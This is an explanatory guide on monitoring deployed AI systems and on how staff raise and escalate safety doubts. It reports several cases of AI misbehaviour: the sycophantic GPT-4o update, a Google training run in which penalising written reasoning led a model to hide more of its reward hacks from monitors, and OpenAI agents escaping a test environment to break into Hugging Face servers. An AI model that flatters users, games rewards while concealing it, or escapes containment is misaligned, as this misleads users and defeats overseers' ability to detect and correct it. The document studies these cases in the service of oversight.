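| Complaints | Harms nobody thought to measure | People who don't know, or can't say, that something went wrong | Little to collect, but the harm has often happened |
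| Staff observations | Odd patterns, with their context | How common a pattern is | Time to listen and follow up |
| Near misses | How a failure unfolds and what stopped it | Lucky escapes that nobody recognises | An investigation of each event |

A small deployer that can afford only two of these should pick two with different weaknesses. Automatic counts and an easy way for staff to report anything odd are both cheap and make a good pair.

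### What a clean record proves

Most of the time these sources turn up nothing, and people have to decide how much comfort to take from that. Statisticians have a simple answer for the case where a system has gone through n independent trials without a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

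(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Thirty clean trials give an upper bound of roughly 10%, and 3,000 give an upper bound of 0.1%. Showing that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 clean trials.

The rule shows how little the nurse's weekly sample can prove. If she reads 200 messages that the assistant ranked as routine and finds none urgent, the upper bound on the urgent share is 3/200, or 1.5%. For 4,950 messages, that is about 74, more than all the urgent messages the group sends in a week.

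Suppose instead that nurses read every message from the group for three weeks, whatever its rank. They would read 15,000 messages, a workload the network has to consider before it agrees, and find about 150 urgent ones. If the assistant misses 4% of those, the nurses should find 6 misses, and chance would usually keep the count between 2 and 11. If it misses 20%, they should find 30, and the count would usually fall between 21 and 40. Because these ranges do not overlap, three weeks is long enough to distinguish the general rate of 4% from the 20% the nurses fear, even though 150 urgent messages is fewer than the 200 or so specified in the log. The check is worse at distinguishing rates that are close together. A true rate of 8% should produce 12 misses, but either 8% or 4% could easily produce 9.

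If the nurses found no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 3/150, or 2%. That would be better than anyone expected from the general test. If the true rate were 4%, the chance of finding no misses in 150 messages would be only about 0.2%, so before accepting the result, the head of nursing should ask how the nurses read the messages. A nurse who can see that the assistant ranked a message as routine may skim it. The network can prevent this by hiding the rank until she has made her own judgement.

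That problem affects the rule in general, because a trial counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed a failure. If reviewers would recognise a fraction d of the failures, the bound rises to 3/(d × n). For nurses who would spot only half of the assistant's misses, a clean run of 150 gives a bound of 4%. The trials also have to be independent, and ten messages from one patient about the same rash are closer to one trial than to ten. After a substantial update, the count starts again from zero.

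### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had conflicting signs from several sources about a new version of its GPT-4o model. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), published a week after the release, is unusually frank about how the company chose between them.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ways to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version's sycophancy included flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger, urging them towards impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

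Before release, OpenAI ran its usual checks. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. The company also has experienced staff talk to each new model at length, which it calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related matters such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the release process.

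The company therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because a few experts felt uneasy about it. It released the update because users had reacted positively, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

OpenAI's release rules made that outcome likely. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, while OpenAI used its measures of other misbehaviour, such as deception, more to track progress than to stop a launch. Testers' unease was not measured, and no rule required OpenAI to act on it. The favourable numbers were also less independent than they looked, because OpenAI had used users' thumbs-up ratings as part of both training and evaluation. A model that had learned to please people would therefore be expected to do well in the A/B test.

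OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April they began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had detected the problem about three days after the rollout began and completed its response after about five.

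Five days is fast for a company of that size, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. Even a large trial can miss rare harms that would affect many people at that scale. If 30,000 trial conversations had included no dangerous reply, the true rate could still be one in 10,000. Assuming one conversation per user each week, that would mean 50,000 dangerous replies a week. OpenAI acknowledged that the behaviour raised concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour, but its account gives no estimate of how many people were harmed.

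The company then said it would treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability and problems with personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was a rough proxy or a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to the release process, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected it to be fairly subtle.

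OpenAI made these promises within days of an embarrassment, and its account cannot show whether they worked. We also can't tell from it how far to trust testers' instincts. OpenAI had released five major updates of this kind in a year, and it doesn't say how often testers felt uneasy about one that turned out fine. If they are uneasy about every update, a rule that lets them block releases would block every update. But OpenAI could have delayed the model without shelving it. When experts sense a problem that the tests don't measure, a company can take a few days to ask them for the conversations that bothered them and build a test around those.

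### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

OpenAI noticed its mistake in days partly because users could see the flattery for themselves. A fault that nobody sees can last for years. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American company that makes patient-record software, released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model scored each patient every 15 minutes, and a high score set off an alert.

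University of Michigan researchers tested Epic's sepsis model on their own hospital's records in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). The records covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, with sepsis in 7% of the stays. The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve, the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's documentation reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

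At the alert level studied, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. The clearest sign of benefit was that the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis, 7% of all sepsis cases, whom clinicians had not promptly treated with antibiotics.

Part of the disagreement with Epic came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which was imprecise and not what mattered to patients. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported Epic's reply that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it would reduce false alarms. That is true, but a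 higher threshold can only increase the number of patients with sepsis whom the model misses, and it was already missing two in three.

The ordinary signs had not exposed the problem, probably because doctors look for sepsis whether or not an alarm sounds. When the model missed a patient, staff often caught the infection anyway, and nothing drew attention to the model's error. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so an alert that followed a doctor's own suspicion could have looked like a success to anyone who did not check which came first.

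The Michigan result came from one hospital system, and the model's performance varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83 across outside studies. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A hospital therefore could not use the developer's figure, or another hospital's, to determine how well the model worked on its own wards.

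Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. Each system kept the old version running silently after switching to the new one, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. The new version scored higher, at 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, but false alarms remain a burden. With the alert level set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That alert level ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied a neighbour's setting could miss many more patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts.

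In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version of the tool. Some may have had good reason, since it worked fairly well in places. But the researchers note that health systems commonly introduce such tools without validating them locally, and a hospital that has not checked can't know whether the tool works well there.

The clinic network could run a small version of the Michigan study by listing the patients who went into hospital within three days of sending a message and checking how the assistant had ranked their messages. This would find some misses that neither complaints nor nurses would reveal, though only after the patient had become seriously ill.

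### How near misses make people bolder

Near misses allow an organisation to learn before anyone is harmed, if people interpret them correctly. For example, a nurse who finishes early one evening might scroll to the bottom of the queue out of curiosity and find a message describing a blood infection. She rings the patient, who gets to hospital in time. The staff could conclude that the AI assistant nearly caused a death, or that the clinic's safeguards work.

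People tend to draw comforting conclusions. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate the manager of a space project. The manager's decisions led to either a success, a failure, or a near miss in which only luck prevented a failure. Participants rated the manager about as well after the near miss as after the success, and clearly worse after the failure.

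Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses also change what people do. In one experiment, all participants read data on how often the equipment failed before making a risky choice, and one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option. They felt safer, although the calculated risk was the same.

Their reaction was partly reasonable, because when nobody knows how dangerous a situation is, coming through it unharmed is some evidence that it is less dangerous than people feared. But one escape is very little evidence, and the participants in the experiment had already been given the failure rate. Choices in a simulation are also easier than choices with a real spacecraft or patient, so the size of the effect in a working organisation is uncertain.

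How people see a near miss seems to affect the risks they take afterwards. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes the summary of follow-up research by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin on natural and man-made disasters. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later danger and took more risks. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened had the opposite effect and encouraged precautions.

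The clinics can apply this by recording what would have happened without the luck. An entry such as "Urgent message at the bottom of the queue, found only because a nurse finished early" shows the danger more clearly than "Patient contacted, no harm", which could lead everyone to relax. The event also counts as a miss in the nurses' figures, whatever happened to the patient. The network may also be legally required to report it to an authority.

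Counting misses rather than injuries also gives an answer much sooner. Suppose one missed message in 50 leads to serious harm, and the assistant misses ten urgent messages a week from non-native writers. After ten weeks it will have missed about 100, and there is still a 13% chance that none of those patients has been seriously harmed. A manager who counted only injuries could therefore see none for ten weeks while the assistant was missing one urgent message in five.

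### When a penalty removes the sign

Punishing whatever produces a useful sign of trouble can remove the sign without fixing the trouble, but organisations are tempted to do it.

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search that text for evidence of cheating. One form of cheating is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task, for instance by altering the test its program is supposed to pass. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, and anyone who tracked only those terms would have reported a great improvement.

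The model continued to cheat. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's safety card reporting that features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to about 36.4% by the end. If the number of hacks grew in line with those features, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number it did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

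Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. In the second run, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that penalising the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. The drop occurred in one small run that did not feed into any product, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models. The model in the first run also still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks, so the sign was weaker but still present. Google gives the result as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Developers can still penalise a hack itself when it appears in the finished work.

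People react to penalties in much the same way. If the clinics' manager sets a target of halving the number of wrongly ranked messages that nurses report, the nurses can meet it within a week by ringing the patients without filling in the form. The manager would do better to set no target for reports and to judge the assistant by a check that does not depend on anyone's willingness to report, such as the comparison with hospital admissions. If reports fall but that comparison shows no improvement, the nurses have probably stopped reporting.

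## Getting staff to voice doubts and get an answer

The clinics' uncertainty log has its first entry because two nurses told someone what they suspected. Many people would have kept quiet with only ten messages to go on and a general test that looked reassuring.

Suppose an analyst at a lender thinks there is a one in five chance that a new credit model treats seasonal workers as unemployed. Checking would take £500 of staff time, and an undetected fault would cost the lender £50,000. On average, hearing the doubt is worth £10,000 to the lender. Even if the chance of a fault were only 2%, it would be worth £1,000, twice the cost of the check. The analyst has less reason to speak up, because there is a four in five chance that they will have held up a release for nothing, and if they are right, most of the benefit goes to other people.

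*An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) is based on interviews with 40 employees, most of whom had kept a concern from their boss. Their most common reason was fear of being thought badly of and damaging relationships they valued. Doubts about AI give people further reasons for silence. A single odd answer may be a fluke. The people who understand the model often work for another company, and a nurse who notices a problem may assume they have already thought of it.

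An organisation that wants to hear doubts early has to accept that most of them will be wrong. If a manager holds false alarms against the staff who raised them, staff will wait for proof, which may come only when a patient is harmed.

### Why better teams can report more errors

Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard Business School, calls the missing condition psychological safety. She defines it as a team's shared belief that its members can safely take risks with one another, such as asking for help, admitting a mistake or questioning a plan.

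She came to the idea through *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), which compared drug errors in eight hospital units with a survey of how well each unit worked together. She expected the better-led units to have fewer errors, but they recorded more. Recorded rates differed about tenfold between units. Investigators had collected the errors over six months by checking charts and asking staff, so the figures depended on what nurses were willing to reveal. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results, then interviewed staff and ranked the units by openness. That ranking closely matched the order of recorded error rates. Nurses in the less open units described being blamed for mistakes, which gave them good reason to hide errors.

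The well-led units most likely reported a larger share of their errors, rather than making more. Eight units are too few to prove this, and nobody knows how many errors each unit made. Even so, a manager who compares two clinics by the number of AI errors their nurses report may praise the one where nurses are afraid to report them.

In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), Edmondson studied 51 teams at a furniture manufacturer. Teams with more psychological safety did more to learn, such as discussing errors and seeking feedback, and teams that did more to learn performed better. She measured all three at about the same time, so success may also have made some teams feel safer.

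Psychological safety helps people voice doubts, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act on them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI products or work on their fairness, safety and privacy. Leaders often resisted staff who argued for such work when it would cost money or delay a launch. In some studies, people said colleagues avoided the work altogether because it had so little support. Data annotators, who label the examples that models learn from, had even less influence. They often worked to tight deadlines for outside vendors and had few ways to object when their instructions seemed biased.

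Most of the reviewed studies used interviews, so they describe what staff experienced but don't measure how often managers dismissed a sound doubt. Deng and colleagues recommend clear paths for escalating a concern to someone with more authority to act on it. But only two of the 161 studies ran controlled experiments, and the review doesn't test which path works best. The review also calls for research inside the companies that build the most capable models, where staff may face different pressures.

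In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives later wrote to OpenAI about the incident, drawing on reporting by The New York Times. According to the letter, two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, and the executives replied that tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

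Those employees spoke up and got an answer, but the answer was about the schedule and did not resolve their doubt. OpenAI has since said that when it replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. Detection is easier in a replay than in live use because the developers know what they are looking for. Still, the result suggests that the doubt justified some delay.

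### From the team meeting to the written objection

Most doubts belong first in a team meeting, where colleagues who know the system can often settle small, early worries in two minutes. Meetings fail to surface doubts when the most senior person gives an opinion first, or when the chair asks "Any concerns?" as everyone is packing up. The chair can do better by asking each person for one thing that bothers them about the release before commenting, and recording anything unsettled in the log. Even then, night staff and contractors may not be at the meeting.

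A named safety contact is someone outside the immediate team whom anyone can approach about a system. This suits a receptionist who has noticed something odd but can't tell whether it is a software fault, a staffing problem or nothing. The contact can also connect doubts from different teams that each looked trivial alone. The arrangement fails if the contact has no time for the job or needs permission from the manager whose launch is in question. There should also be a deputy for when the contact is on holiday. Contractors and annotators need the contact's details as much as employees do.

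When discussion has failed and a decision is close, an employee can write down an objection that the decision-maker must answer in writing. A useful objection fits on a page. The employee can take most of it from the uncertainty log and add what they want done in the meantime. The decision-maker then accepts the objection, rejects it with reasons, or sets a date for deciding. OpenAI's testers had no such right when the flattering version of GPT-4o made them uneasy. If they had, they could have asked for a short delay, and the decision-maker would have had to explain any refusal.

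At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee can file a formal "differing professional opinion", which a panel reviews. The employee can suggest panel members and appeal the decision. Few deployers need anything so elaborate, but two features are worth copying even in a small firm: someone other than the original decision-maker reviews the objection, and the employee gets reasons for the decision.

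Written objections suit experienced staff who can set out a technical argument. They deter people who are unsure of their English or worried about their job security, and a manager can simply reply "noted, proceeding as planned". The organisation should therefore reject any reply that does not address the evidence. It should also set a deadline for replies based on how quickly harm could occur, since an answer in 30 days would have come far too late for GPT-4o.

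### Anonymous lines, boards and outside help

An anonymous line suits someone who fears their own manager or has seen colleagues punished. It works better for misconduct than for technical doubts. A report of a forged test result gives an investigator something definite to look for, while "the model seems worse at Portuguese" usually needs a conversation about examples. Software that lets the two sides exchange messages without revealing a name makes that conversation possible, but the examples may still identify the person if, say, only three people have seen them.

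An organisation can also have a hotline that its staff don't trust. When OpenAI insiders publicly called for better whistleblower protection in June 2024, the company responded in part by pointing to its anonymous "integrity hotline", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. If a hotline receives no calls, staff may have no concerns, or they may not believe it is anonymous.

Control A.3.3 of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation, requires a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's role in relation to an AI system, at any stage of the system's life. The accompanying guidance recommends confidentiality or anonymity, access for contractors as well as employees, qualified staff with powers to investigate, timely escalation to management, protection from reprisals and a response within a suitable time. This is a good list for a deployer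 starting from nothing, but the guidance is optional, and an organisation can leave out a control if it justifies doing so. A certificate shows that an auditor found a process, but not that staff such as nurses know about it.

The board is a suitable place to take doubts about senior managers, or about a risk those managers have already decided to accept, because directors can overrule a chief executive. But directors meet rarely, know the system mainly through what executives tell them, and may pass the concern back to the people it is about. Going to the board can also have consequences for the employee. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who sent directors a memo about weak security after a major incident. By his account, human resources gave him an official warning for doing so. This is only his side of the story, but colleagues who heard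 it would hesitate to write to a director. A board that wants to hear from staff should tell them directly that they may write, and name the director who will read the letter.

Someone who does not know whether a doubt is serious may want confidential outside advice before using any of these routes. A lawyer can explain which disclosures are safe. For technical questions, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit project that supports employees of AI companies, runs a service called Third Opinion. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes it as an anonymous way to consult independent experts without revealing confidential information. An expert could tell a worried engineer whether the behaviour is well known and harmless. But an outside adviser can't change the system, and a question stripped of every confidential detail may be too vague to answer.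 Adding those details may break the engineer's contract.

A regulator can demand documents and impose penalties without relying on the company's goodwill. Reporting to one suits someone with evidence of a broken law or a grave danger, particularly if managers have ignored or hidden it. It is a poor way to settle an open technical question, because the regulator may lack the staff to examine a model and may take months to reply. The regulator may also have no power over a harm that is legal.

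### What OpenAI promises its staff

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first leading AI developer to publish its internal whistleblowing policy. The 2024 and 2026 versions of the policy treat honest doubts differently.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) limited AI safety concerns to violations of a law, a regulation or a company policy. If an employee thought a launch was unwise but broke no rule, that counted as a concern about a "business or policy decision". OpenAI would refer it to the team responsible for the subject, which could be the team whose judgement the employee doubted. The company could choose whether to give feedback.

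OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026) has a separate category for AI safety concerns. It covers any good-faith concern that a product or model could pose a risk of harm. Examples include gaps in red-teaming and weak monitoring. Employees need only reasonably believe that the concern should receive more attention. OpenAI encourages staff to raise such matters in ordinary discussion first, but they can also go to the Compliance team or use the anonymous Integrity Line. Compliance consults specialists and may pass the concern to senior leadership, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

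This is an improvement because a tester no longer has to allege wrongdoing to use the formal route. AIWI had made 13 recommendations on the earlier policy and judged that the new one significantly or partly met eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived, so they may not have caused the changes.

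AIWI's assessment is too generous in crediting the policy with firm timelines, which are acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30 days. Those deadlines belong to the misconduct procedure, and OpenAI sets none for AI safety concerns. For these, Compliance promises to tell the person when the review has ended. The review checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and the policy specifies that it is not a formal investigation. A review could therefore end with the finding that the proper executives had considered the matter, and the employee might never learn why they disagreed.

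That purpose is defensible, because compliance officers are not the best judges of whether a model is safe, and a company can't reopen every decision that somebody dislikes. But an employee with a technical doubt wants to know how the decision-makers interpreted the evidence. OpenAI could meet that need by adding a deadline for replies and a short written reason, which could leave out information the employee is not allowed to see.

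AIWI lists other gaps. The policy describes no appeal and no way for staff to take a concern directly to the board's safety committee. It is unclear how independent Compliance is from executives, or whether an employee could enforce the company's promise not to retaliate. OpenAI's arrangements may be better in practice than the written policy suggests. The main text has also lost a useful sentence from 2024 that banned trying to find out who had made an anonymous report. The new version instead offers a technical assurance that the company cannot see the data that would identify the sender.

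### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. Its whistleblower rules cover frontier developers, which are companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The European Union's whistleblower directive is older and much broader, and has expressly covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026.

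| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees of frontier developers whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, job applicants, former staff and others with a work connection |
| What they must have reason to believe | The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or the developer has broken the Act | The information is true and concerns a breach of EU law in an area the directive covers |
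| Who may receive the report | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem | The employer's internal channel or a competent authority, and the public in limited cases |
| What reply they can expect | Monthly updates on anonymous internal reports, from large developers | Acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months |

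Neither law requires proof, and both can protect a person who turns out to be wrong. But the person's belief must concern something the law covers, and many honest doubts do not qualify. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A tester at a frontier developer might fear that a new model will encourage some lonely users to stop taking their medication. This could be fatal, but it would harm people one at a time rather than in a single incident. The tester's warning would probably fall outside SB 53 unless the developer had also broken that law, for instance by ignoring its own published safety framework.

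Other Californian law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of almost any state or federal rule, but the tester may not know of any such breach. In the EU, a worker can report a reasonable suspicion of a likely breach. However, some of the AI Act's duties do not apply yet, so failing to meet them would probably not count as a breach. SB 53 would not protect the clinics' nurses, because the clinics do not train models on the scale it covers, and their supplier probably does not either. Health-care law might protect the nurses, depending on where they work.

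Whether the law protects staff who report a concern depends on whom they tell as well as what they report. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, explains that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or raise the matter inside the company, but not those who take the same information to a private safety organisation or a journalist. In the EU, according to OpenAI's appendix for its European employees, staff may go public if they have already reported the matter and nobody took proper action in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. They may also go public if they reasonably fear that the authority would expose them to retaliation or that somebody would destroy the evidence.

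Legal protection also works mostly after the event, by letting a dismissed employee sue. AIWI cites research finding that over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally, and suggests that raising concerns internally may increase the risk of retaliation. The figure doesn't show this, because if nine in ten whistleblowers start with their own employer, internal reporters would make up about nine in ten cases even if every route were equally risky. AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer before raising a high-stakes concern is still sound, because whether the law applies can depend on whom the employee tells.

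### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been its technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator it had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), they wrote that such sudden dismissals were "chilling the open culture" of the company and that staff were now afraid to speak. They urged OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors. They denied leaking concerns about monitoring to the press or doing anything wrong in their dealings with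 METR.

Each also described what the company had told them. Korbak said a manager cited the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that Balesni was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and that he said he had never shared the company's intellectual property. Wang said the company's stated reason was her access to an executive's email. She said she had needed it for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department never did.

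OpenAI denied punishing the researchers for their views. Its investigation found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo, a research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

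OpenAI has not disclosed what information it believes the three mishandled, who received it, or which rules they broke. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Constantin relays reports that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, a safety organisation that had worked with METR on the investigation. OpenAI's policy of January 2026 lists using "non-approved communication channels" as an example of misconduct, so the chats could have broken a rule even if they contained no secrets. But people also turn on disappearing messages for ordinary privacy.

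On these facts, either account could be true, and so could parts of both, because someone can raise a sound doubt and mishandle information while doing it. Karl Koch, who co-leads AIWI, took the researchers' side in a Fortune opinion piece. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) treats the dismissals as evidence that letting AI companies regulate themselves is dangerous. That goes further than the evidence, since nobody outside the company has examined the alleged violations. Bullock withheld judgment on the dismissals until more was known.

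Whoever is right, an employee who cannot tell which conversation Korbak lost his job over will find it safest to avoid evaluators, and then the evaluators learn less. OpenAI could have reduced this damage without publishing any secrets. It could have given each person specific reasons in writing and had someone independent of the managers involved review the decision. It could also have given everyone else examples of what they may and may not tell an outside evaluator.

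In a letter dated 29 October, House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to fire staff for sharing safety information, and to explain by 13 November what the three had shared and why that justified dismissal. The researchers had also feared that OpenAI would use the case to end its work with METR, but METR was among the four outside assessors that OpenAI announced in mid-November. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised.

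### The case for confidentiality, and the choice to go public

OpenAI has serious reasons to control what staff tell outsiders. Rivals could copy its methods, and intruders could use a description of its infrastructure. When OpenAI (2026) announced its revised policy, it argued that its technology also matters to US national security. It said it would still forbid staff to reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures. Bullock thinks the law probably should not protect disclosures to private safety groups, because employees could then decide for themselves which organisations to trust with dangerous knowledge and might choose badly.

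Confidentiality can help people raise doubts. A company that expects leaks will let fewer employees see its test results, so fewer will be able to notice problems, and it will hesitate to let evaluators in. Deployers also have duties of confidentiality. The clinics' nurses could not post the misranked messages online to prove their point, because the messages belong to patients.

These arguments justify limiting the details people pass on, but not stopping someone from telling an approved evaluator that a doubt exists or asking the evaluator to look at a particular test. According to Chan, the letter said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. If companies want staff to do this, they need to agree in advance who checks the material and how quickly, because a review that takes a month can come too late for an urgent question.

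An employee who no longer trusts any private route can still resign and speak publicly. Jacob Coxon did so in September 2026, leaving Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, with dire warnings about where AI was heading. NPR reported that the break-in at Hugging Face, a failure at a rival company, had contributed to the resignation, and that it caught the attention of lawmakers and others outside the field. Resigning publicly suits doubts about the direction of a company or a whole industry, which no safety contact could resolve. A public warning can also reach people who would never read an internal objection.

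Someone who resigns over a doubt loses their income, their access to the evidence, and the chance to object to the next release from inside. Confidentiality agreements usually continue after the job ends, so the person may have to warn the public without the facts that would make the warning convincing. If the doubt is narrow, such as whether an assistant misses urgent messages from one group of patients, resigning would mostly remove one of the few people who knew to ask about it.

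## Deciding what to do while the question is open

The clinics' log entry comes up for review on 16 March. The nurses still have only a suspicion based on ten messages, the supplier still has only a general miss rate of 4%, and the 200 urgent messages needed to answer the question are weeks away. In the meantime, the network can either let the assistant go on ranking messages from non-native writers unchecked, or have nurses read all 5,000 of those messages each week, whatever their rank. Putting off the decision has the same effect as choosing the first option, because the assistant keeps running.

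### Who decides, and who has to prove what

Organisations often assign gathering evidence and acting on it to different people. At the clinics, the head of nursing is responsible for the question and collects the evidence. The medical director is better placed to decide, because they answer for both patients' safety and the cost of nurses' time. A project manager whose success depends on the rollout would be more affected by the cost than by the danger. The supplier should provide evidence but have no vote.

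Anyone who could be harmed by the decision or who knows something about the harm should be able to object. That includes the two nurses, the receptionists and a patients' advocate. They should get a written answer but not a veto, because a veto would let the most cautious person make every decision.

The choice is rarely between trusting a system completely and switching it off. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, expresses this with a weight α between 0 and 1:

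action taken = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × recommendation of the older, validated method

Dixon argues that α should depend mainly on outside evidence of the AI's reliability and on the risk, rather than on how confident the AI claims to be. In simulations, a policy that kept adjusting α scored best when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that immediately moved back towards the older method did better. Dixon designed the adjusting policy to maximise the same kind of score used to compare the policies, so its success is weak evidence of how it would perform in a real office. The idea is still useful without the mathematics. For example, having nurses read the doubtful group's messages sets α to zero for those 5,000 and leaves it at one for the other 45,000.

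When there is little evidence, the decision may also depend on who has to prove their case, because neither side can. Suppose the network considers any miss rate up to 5% safe. Two misses in ten fit a true rate anywhere from 3% to 56%, so the nurses can't prove that the rate is above 5%, and the project manager can't prove that it is below. The assistant therefore carries on alone if the burden of proof is on the nurses, but the nurses start reading if it is on the project manager.

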